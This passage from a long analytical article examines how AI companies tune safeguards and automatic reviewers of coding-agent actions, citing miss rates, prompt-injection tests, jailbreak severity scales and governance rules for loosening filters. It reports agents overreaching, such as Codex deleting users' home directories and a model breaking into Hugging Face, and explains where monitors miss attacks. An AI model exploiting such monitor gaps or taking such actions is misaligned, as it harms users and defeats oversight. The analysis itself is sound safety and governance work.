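Of every 10,000 ordinary actions, the reasoning step approves about 810 that the quick check had flagged. It also approves some dangerous actions that the quick check had flagged, and these make up more than half of the missed overreaching actions. Anthropic therefore accepted more missed harm in exchange for fewer interruptions, as the operator in the invented chatbot example did by raising the filter's threshold. Unlike that operator, Anthropic measured and published both types of error.

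The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate on similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Someone who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

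Anthropic has since improved the classifier, partly with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code and where it was going. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic has not published a new figure for the 52 real actions, so we don't know how far the 17% has fallen.

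### Whom the new default affects

In the engineering report, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved each action carefully. It recommended auto mode for people who skipped prompts, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the time.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although scripted runs still began with manual approval. The change moved people who had never chosen a mode and had therefore been approving actions by hand. Users who had chosen to bypass approval prompts had the most to gain from automatic review, but they kept their setting. Some were asked once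 whether they wanted to switch.

The case for the new default therefore depends on how poorly ordinary users reviewed commands, which is why the experiment matters. A user who reviewed commands carefully but never opened the settings may be less safe under the new default than before.

Auto mode could also increase the number of dangerous actions that agents attempt. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, and business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 11%. At those rates, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the total harm to match that under manual approval.

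### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used a model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

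This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in. Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users switch to manual approval for risky work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when Claude works on production systems. Such sessions can cause more damage however well the user reviews them, so they would raise the figure for manual approval even if both kinds of review were equally good.

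Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in both companies' products. The testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. The reviewer made a much bigger difference in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the tests left out any protections in the companies' browser tools.

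Coding agents that run without review or a sandbox can do serious damage. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted some users' files. He said the deletions happened most often when Codex had full access with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. The model tried to redefine the user's home directory as a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux gave no rates, so the statement does not show how often Auto-review would have prevented the deletions.

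### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own employees' use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three.

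Trębacz and colleagues measured usability on a sample of real requests that users had approved in March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This treats the users' approvals as correct, although the same article argues that people often approve commands without understanding them. If some of the requests were dangerous, approving them counted as a success, and Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%.

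OpenAI measured safety largely on synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the synthetic overreaching actions. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of the extra misses were not very serious.

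The synthetic figures may be optimistic. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions but only 5.7% of synthetic data leaks, though the two tests also covered different kinds of action. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks succeeded about 31% as often with Auto-review as with full access, a much weaker result than 99.3%. Some of those attacks may never have reached the reviewer, since it reviews only requests to cross a boundary. OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

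### The July 2026 reversal

A bad change to an automatic reviewer's instructions can affect every user at once, whereas a tired developer who approves a bad command usually affects one project. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released Codex version 0.144.0 with new instructions for Guardian, its automatic reviewer, that were supposed to catch more dangerous operations. Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* reports that Guardian then mistook ordinary uploads to private code repositories for data theft and blocked routine software publishing and scripts that replace old passwords. OpenAI undid the change four days later, in version 0.144.2.

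The rollback is better documented than the false blocks. Vaughan quotes a release note in which OpenAI said it had restored the previous policy after "rolling back a prompting regression". But Vaughan's source for the blocked uploads is the release notes for 0.144.0, which OpenAI published before users could have reported problems with that release. Most of the complaints that Vaughan lists concern a different classifier, used to detect hacking.

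Users may not have known that the reviewer had changed. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) lists a new approval mode, a login feature and usage credits as the headline features, but not the new instructions. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), which dates the release to 9 July, does not list them either.

There is no known public measurement of how many overreaching actions the stricter version correctly caught. Anthropic left a similar gap in the public record when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter. OpenAI may have had internal figures, and rolling back quickly was reasonable if the reviewer was blocking everyday work. But after a rollback, the reviewer again misses whatever the old version missed. If the stricter version had caught 97% of overreaching actions instead of 90%, for example, it would have been worth keeping and correcting how it handled private uploads.

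OpenAI said it had accepted "modestly reduced recall" in a separate tool that checks code for bugs, meaning the tool misses slightly more of them, in exchange for fewer false alarms. It argued that users bypass a defense that is slow or noisy, and the bypassed prompts in Claude Code and Codex support this. But the argument justifies a less strict reviewer of agents' actions only if the company knows how much protection it is giving up. It is also weaker for such a reviewer because a stolen password is often harder to fix than a missed bug.

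Anthropic changed Claude Code to check whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs, and to pass the result to the classifier. The classifier can then distinguish safe uploads from dangerous ones without becoming more permissive in general. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one could be a leak.

OpenAI tightened its reviewer again within weeks. On 5 August it released safer review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026). It was still changing Guardian in November. The entries in *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026) describe technical changes, such as reserving more room for command results, but give no catch rates.

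### Less human review of finished code

Anthropic is also reducing the time people spend reviewing code that agents have written. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that the team aims to cut human review as far as it can without increasing incidents or reverts (changes it has to undo).

Of these cases, this one comes closest to the reasoning behind an error budget, because the team uses reliability measures to decide how much human checking it needs. A change that broke the product would quickly show up in those measures. But a security flaw that nobody exploited for a year would not raise either measure during that year, even if a human reviewer would have caught it.

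## Proposals for budgets that count missed harm

An error budget that counts false blocks but not missed harm gives a company a reason to loosen its filter. Four papers from 2026 propose budgets or limits that also cover harmful mistakes, so that a bad month could lead a company to tighten a safeguard. None reports testing its proposal on a live service.

### Weighting failures by severity

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a limit on weighted failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The limit is 1 for systems that help make decisions such as credit approvals, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments.

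```
share of budget used = (sum of weights / thousands of requests) / limit
```

Bajaj gives a hypothetical example of a credit system with 100,000 requests a month, one critical failure and one high-severity failure. The weights of the two failures add up to 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget. The paper reports 50% and rates the system as "warning", but the system is healthy under the paper's own formula.

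The weights are also far too close together to account for rare, serious harm. If the chatbot in the earlier example had no filter and gave critical answers to all 100 harmful requests a day, it would use only 3% of the strictest budget. And if false blocks counted as low-severity failures, raising the filter's threshold would remove 7,500 points for false blocks and add 45 for harmful answers, so loosening the filter would still use less of the budget.

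The formula counts only failures that somebody observes. Bajaj examined 36 public incidents and found that 19 had set off no alert. People discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The sample comes from sources such as court records and regulatory filings, so the true share could be quite different. Still, a budget that omits such failures will overstate how much of the allowance remains.

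### Tying an agent's autonomy to its budget

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the error budget to the decisions of AI agents. Besides ordinary failures, they count invented actions, policy breaches, cost overruns and actions outside the agent's authority. The remaining budget then determines how much the agent may do alone:

```
budget = (1 − objective) × number of decisions
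autonomy = g(remaining budget), where g never falls as the remaining budget rises
```

An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a month under a 99.5% objective is allowed 50 bad ones. As the budget runs down, the company moves decisions back to human reviewers, and once it is gone the agent gets no new powers. Thurgood's policy stops releases when the budget is exhausted, whereas this proposal adds a safeguard.

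The weak point is human review. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so moving decisions from an automatic reviewer to a tired person could make an agent less safe. Telukunta and colleagues themselves argue that unaided human oversight fails at scale, and want companies to check that reviewers can handle peak load. An agent whose violations go unnoticed would also keep its autonomy. The paper's three studies examine reported failures, available tools and public deployments, but not this rule.

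### Separate limits, prices and caps

In LiSA, the filter that learns from user reports, the separate thresholds for rules that refuse requests and rules that allow them amount to separate error limits. If a rule passes a threshold τ, and its cautious accuracy estimate has a chance δ (normally 5%) of being too high, Kim and colleagues prove that the rule's expected error is at most:

```
(1 − τ) + δ
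```

At the default threshold of 0.55, this comes to 50%, a guarantee no better than chance. Raising the threshold to 0.95 for rules that allow requests would reduce it to 10%. A new rule that loosens the filter would then need 58 supporting cases and no contradictions, while one that tightens it would still need only five supporting cases.

That asymmetry is attractive, but Kim and colleagues say they have not validated it. Their simulations lasted five to ten days, and the surviving rules often became so well supported that varying the thresholds would have revealed little. The guarantee also applies to each general rule separately, not to the share of harmful requests the whole filter misses.

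Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, divide failures into those with a defensible price and those without one. A priced failure costs its probability per request, p, multiplied by the damage it does, L. A severe harm has no price, only a maximum probability, ε:

```
net value = utility − λ × (running costs + sum of p × L)
subject to p ≤ ε for every severe harm
```

Here λ converts costs into the same units as utility. Running costs include retries and human review.

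Suppose each false block on the chatbot costs 5 cents. Raising the filter's threshold avoids 15,000 of them a day, which saves $750. If the 15 extra harmful answers are insults that each do $1 of damage, the change is worthwhile. But if they are weapons instructions, and the cap is one per million requests, the operator can't make the change however much it saves, because missed harm would rise from 0.5 to 2 per million.

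Of the four designs, this one best protects a safeguard, because no saving can compensate for breaking the cap, but it is purely conceptual. Operators benefit from low damage estimates and loose caps, so Abbas and colleagues say that operators should not set these numbers alone and should publish the reasons for them. They also want the caps to apply equally to low-value and high-value requests, which would prevent a company from switching off a filter for its premium customers.

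### A two-sided rule in numbers

A simpler rule would set one limit for false blocks and another for missed harm. Suppose the chatbot's filter may wrongly block at most 0.1% of harmless requests and miss at most 10% of harmful ones. The operator tests it with planted harmful prompts, and it passes only if the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is below 10%. Nobody may loosen the filter while it fails this test or has no current result.

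| Setting | Harmless requests blocked | Planted prompts missed | Upper estimate of miss rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0.2% | 50 of 1,000 | About 6% | Too many false blocks, so the operator may look for a looser setting |
| Higher threshold | 0.05% | 200 of 1,000 | About 22% | Not allowed |
| Threshold in between | 0.09% | 80 of 1,000 | 9.6% | Allowed |
| Same, with a smaller test | 0.09% | 8 of 100 | About 14% | Not allowed until a larger test |

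Under this rule, a company can't loosen the filter until it has measured missed harm, whereas an ordinary error budget doesn't penalize it for failing to measure. The rule would still permit a quick rollback like OpenAI's in July 2026 if the company had kept a current measurement for the old version.

Sometimes no threshold will meet the limits on both missed harm and false blocks. The operator then has to build a better classifier, give verified users separate access or accept the false blocks. Someone will probably suggest raising the missed-harm limit instead, so the person responsible for customer complaints should not be able to approve that alone. GitLab's double approval for budget exceptions is a reasonable model.

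A percentage limit doesn't account for the number of attacks. If harmful requests rose from 100 a day to 1,000, an 8% miss rate would mean 80 harmful answers a day instead of eight, and the filter would still be within the limit. The operator could also cap the estimated daily total of harmful answers.

### Estimating what a filter misses

When harmful requests are this rare, reading a random sample of answered requests is too slow to be practical. Reviewers can find them faster by reading the requests that scored just below the blocking threshold. If ten of the 20 harmful requests missed at the higher threshold were among the 20,000 highest-scoring answered requests, a reviewer would find one in every 2,000 read, compared with one in every 500,000 in a random sample. But this method misses harmful requests that the classifier scored low, including those that use a good jailbreak.

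Planted prompts avoid this problem, since the tester knows that each one is harmful. The difficulty is that a perfect result proves less than it seems to. If a filter's true miss rate is m, it catches all of n independent prompts with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − m)^n = 0.05
m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
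```

For a perfect score on 300 prompts, m is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a perfect score on about 3,000 prompts, and lowering it to 0.01% would require one on about 30,000. On the chatbot's traffic, a 1% miss rate is one harmful answer a day.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which they rarely are. If the 300 prompts are 30 attacks, each reworded ten times, and all ten versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results. The upper limit is then 9.5%.

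Attackers benefit from the same arithmetic. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each failure. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than six hours.

A miss rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures a model's safety on standard prompts and again under publicly known jailbreaks, then reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". A two-sided rule should specify which of these figures its limit applies to, because a company could easily pass on standard prompts and fail under attack.

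*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a result with no misses. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. This is strong evidence that Claude's safeguards are better, but it doesn't show how well they would work against more sophisticated techniques.

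Outside researchers can also tell developers about misses, if they have somewhere to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says developers often give researchers no clear way to reach the right team, and that its authors had to rely on personal contacts. It also says that Anthropic has an open channel for reporting jailbreaks related to hacking, but a tightly restricted program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. There are good reasons to keep weapons information confidential, but if fewer outsiders can take part, the company may learn least about misses where a single one could do the most damage.

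### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software companies usually grade security flaws by severity. Atlassian's *Severity Levels for Security Issues*, for example, sorts vulnerabilities into levels and includes a timeline for fixing them. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

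| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

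The total places the jailbreak on one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a public prompt that disables safety behavior across many kinds of attack as CJS-4 and a database attack copied from common tutorials as CJS-0.

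Reviewers can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if there is no quick fix, or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous. The ban on lowering it is a sensible protection against commercial pressure, although a company that wanted a lower rating could still dispute the four scores.

Anthropic says it will match its response to a jailbreak's severity, but its June announcement described a response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. It will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for that class as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The scale would do more to protect safeguards if every level had a deadline, as severity levels for ordinary software flaws often do.

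Each CJS level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would count 125 times as much as a CJS-1, whereas Bajaj's heaviest weight is six times the lightest. The scale could therefore provide better weights for a harm budget, but it can't be used to count missed harm because it grades only the jailbreaks that somebody has found.

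Using this scale for a budget would also create a problem, because capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before its disclosure in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that does so today adds nothing, since every scanner detects it. That is a fair way to judge the extra harm from one jailbreak. But when a company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, jailbreaks of every other model may become less severe on this scale. A budget weighted by severity would then let all the other developers miss more jailbreaks.

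Anthropic also has an interest in this criterion. During the export-control dispute in June, it argued that weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. On the draft scale, that argument would probably put the bypass at or near CJS-0. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating in November. A shared standard should make ratings more consistent, though it would still come from the companies whose models are rated.

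### Should catastrophic harm have a budget?

Budgets work best for frequent, minor harms. A company whose filter misses 50 insults a day can count them, notice when the number rises and correct the filter before they do much damage. Budgets work less well for catastrophic harms, because the first failure may be the disaster the budget was supposed to prevent.

A budget also lets a company use whatever is left of it. Google advises beating a reliability target only slightly, and if a company applied that advice to missed harm, a year without a disaster would give it room to loosen the filter.

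There is also a moral objection, which is that the people a weapon would kill never agreed to the risk and get nothing from the chatbot's faster or more helpful replies. Abbas and colleagues accept this point for their prices. By default, they assign any harm that falls on people who did not accept the risk to the class with a cap and no price.

Any cap above zero still permits some catastrophes, so it would have to be extremely small. At 10 million requests a day, a cap of one catastrophe per billion requests would allow three or four a year. To expect fewer than one every 1,000 years, the operator would need a cap of about one per 3.7 trillion requests. No one could confirm that rate by testing, since that would take about 11 trillion independent tests without a miss.

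Supporters of these budgets reply that every threshold already implies one. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests lets 5% through, whether or not anyone has written that down. The only way to let none through is to not offer the service. Abbas and colleagues note that the threshold may be hidden in a prompt or a business rule, and argue that people can audit and challenge an explicit ledger but not an implicit one. In 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment to keep catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels", which implies that some level is acceptable.

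An operator can accept that reply without treating the implied risk as an amount it may use up. It can publish its best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, along with the tests behind the estimate, and still refuse to loosen a filter just because the year has gone well. Before loosening a filter against weapons instructions, the operator would need evidence that the new version misses no more than the old one.

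## Company policies and laws on weakening a safeguard

A company can usually loosen a filter without asking anyone outside the company. Leading AI developers have published frameworks for managing their most serious risks, and GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in the EU, California and New York. But the frameworks and laws deal mainly with new models, serious incidents and changes to the frameworks themselves, and much less with adjustments to a safeguard already in use.

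### OpenAI: executives decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these capabilities needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

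OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, who come from across the company and serve one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. The group can therefore warn against loosening a safeguard but can't prevent it. The board can reverse a decision.

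The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI's staff choose a measure and a minimum score for every safeguard. Some suggested measures resemble reliability targets, such as how quickly human monitors must respond and how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak.

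It is less clear whether loosening a filter requires a new report. OpenAI applies the framework to a significant change in how it deploys a model if the change makes the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are releasing a model's weights, letting customers retrain it, and adding significant features. If a report relied on a filter missing only 5% of harmful requests, a change that raised the miss rate to 20% should also qualify. But OpenAI itself decides whether a change qualifies, and the advisory group settles doubtful cases.

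AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for not stating how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". This omission matters more when a company changes a safeguard than when it first adopts one, because executives can accept weaker evidence for the new version than for the old one and still call it sufficient.

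In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. But when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the 2025 version.

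OpenAI now also requires classifiers to check every token (a word or part of one) during the training of its most capable models, and aims to have an alert raised within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), this takes about 20% more computation. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. As the memory of that incident fades, somebody will probably suggest checking fewer tokens to save money, and the new framework should specify who could approve that.

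### Anthropic: changes can come before the report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals more directly with changes to safeguards. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and promises either to keep the safeguards as the report describes them or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next Risk Report. It also promises "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

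Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The policy doesn't require anyone to approve a particular filter change in advance, and the public may not learn of one for months.

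Anthropic promises that models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons will have classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Robustness here means how hard the classifiers are to get around, so the company could keep this promise while blocking a narrower range of requests.

Changing the policy itself takes more effort. The board must approve each new version after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new version and a list of changes by the date it takes effect. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

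This log shows how a company can loosen a target after missing it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). Its new policy doubled the interval to six months, and Anthropic explained that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. The policy also replaced a numerical safety buffer with a more general requirement. Some of Anthropic's evaluations had not been designed to establish that buffer.

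Both decisions may have been sensible. Google likewise lets teams relax a reliability target they keep missing if customers are happy. But customers can tell a company whether a website is reliable enough, whereas nobody can report that a test for catastrophic risk was stricter than necessary. Anthropic now says it will try not to lower the goals in its safety roadmap just because it can't meet them.

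A company can also change the threshold at which safeguards are required without changing the safeguards themselves. Two weeks before launching Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that could help develop novel biological or chemical weapons. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The summary doesn't show whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to reach, but Anthropic published a marked-up version of the policy so that readers could compare the old and new wording.

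### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
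- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The requirement to stay ahead of the competitor could be very easy to meet. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3 at least 64% of the time, so a developer whose own safeguards failed half the time could still say it was more protective. The condition on overall risk therefore has to provide most of the protection, but it also gets weaker as dangerous models spread, because each additional one adds less to the total risk.

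Anthropic originally committed in its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to keep its models' risks at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it does not.

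If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is a stronger internal check than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's executives can decide without their advisory group. But OpenAI's conditions are more specific about the safeguards.

Google DeepMind has also linked its safeguards to competitors' behavior. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model with certain dangerous capabilities could go into general release only after a company governance body had found its safety case adequate. But the company warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

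### What the laws require

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes it as the first US law to set safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic AI risks.

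| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents to report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Catastrophic harm, certain injuries and deaths, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
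| Changes to a company's framework | Give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission's power to enforce them was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

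California sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A critical safety incident can also be a loss of control, or someone stealing or altering a model's weights, if it results in death or injury. Loosening a filter is none of these, so a company that removed half its protection against weapons requests would have no incident to report until one of them happened.

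SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids them to make materially false statements about doing so. This gives legal force to promises that were once voluntary, but companies decide which promises to include. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California and EU rules, separately from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate document for SB 53. California law therefore might not require either company to publish a justification for rewriting its better-known policy.

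The EU Code comes closest to regulating changes to safeguards. A company must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. If it later has grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the reasoning, it must update its report to the AI Office. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must complete the update before releasing the change in Europe.

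That rule could apply when a company makes a filter much weaker, but the company might argue that a classifier running alongside a model is not part of the model. It could also decide that the change was too small to matter. The AI Office would then have to notice the change and disagree, which would be hard without the filter's miss rates from before and after the change.

### The rules applied to three changes

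The table applies these rules to three changes from the earlier cases. "Hypothetical" means that the change came before the rule took effect.

| Change | Company's own policy | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No report needed, because flattery is outside the three areas that OpenAI tracks | Hypothetical: no incident report, but a published report on the new version if it counted as a substantially modified frontier model | Hypothetical: no report on the update itself, but one on any death or serious harm to health that it led to |
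| Anthropic's narrower biology filter for Fable 5, August 2026 | Describe it in the next Risk Report if noteworthy | No incident report; publication and a justification only if Anthropic materially changed its compliance framework | Updated report if the change materially undermined the case for accepting the risk |
| OpenAI's Codex rollback, July 2026 | Probably no new Safeguards Report, because OpenAI restored an earlier version | No incident report | Probably no update, for the same reason |

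Applying New York's act to any of the three cases would be hypothetical, and none of the changes appears to be the kind of incident the act was written for.

The GPT-4o update shows the largest gap. OpenAI released it nine days after publishing a new version of its framework, which had moved persuasion to other policies. The rules for catastrophic risk did not apply to a chatbot that flattered hundreds of millions of people and may have worsened some users' delusions. A company could fill this gap without treating flattery as a catastrophe, by applying a simpler approval rule to all its safeguards.

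The case for disclosure is clearest for the biology filter, because it protects against one of the harms that all these rules were written to prevent. Anthropic announced the change but did not give the old and new miss rates. Its policy requires a Risk Report to discuss how effective its safeguards are, but not to include those rates.

The Codex rollback restored instructions that OpenAI had been using a few days earlier. A rule requiring a full new assessment first would have kept a faulty reviewer in place for little benefit.

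### A sign-off independent of the product team

OpenAI's security rules for High-capability models require staff to authorize, document, test and approve every modification to its systems, and more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI could apply the same procedure to changes in classifier thresholds and in the instructions given to automatic reviewers. The approver should not report to the person responsible for the product's growth or customer complaints.

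An approver's independence can be hard to maintain. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whichever account is right, a reorganization can eliminate a sign-off that depends on one internal team. Requiring the company to tell the board before it removes or reassigns the approver would make this harder to do quietly.

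The main drawback of requiring independent sign-off is delay. In the invented chatbot example, raising the filter's threshold each day avoided 15,000 false blocks and let through 15 more harmful answers. A two-week review would leave 210,000 harmless requests blocked and prevent 210 harmful answers. That delay is worthwhile only if the harm is severe, so it makes sense to reserve independent sign-off for filters against severe harms and let product teams adjust the rest, as long as they record their changes.

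### A public log of threshold changes

Anthropic's list of policy revisions could be a model for a log of changes to the filters. An entry should give the date, the reason, who approved the change, and both error rates before and after it. It should also give the total change since the filter's launch, because a company could loosen a filter substantially through small steps that each look unimportant.

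A log of safeguard changes could help attackers, who could use a description of what a filter now allows to disguise a dangerous request. But companies often have to tell customers about such changes anyway, as Anthropic did in August. The exact threshold, test prompts and remaining weaknesses are more sensitive, and few customers need them.

The company could give the full entry to a regulator and publish a shorter one. Anthropic already commits to disclosing every redaction in its public Risk Reports and giving a brief reason where it can. The same practice would show readers of a log when a company had withheld a miss rate. A short delay before publication would also give the company time to fix weaknesses it discovered after the change.

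Logs also take work to maintain, and a company that changes its filters daily could bury the important entries among hundreds of trivial ones. A threshold for logging would help. For example, the company could log only changes that raise the estimated miss rate for a severe harm, or that are made without a current estimate of that rate.

### Outside testing before loosening

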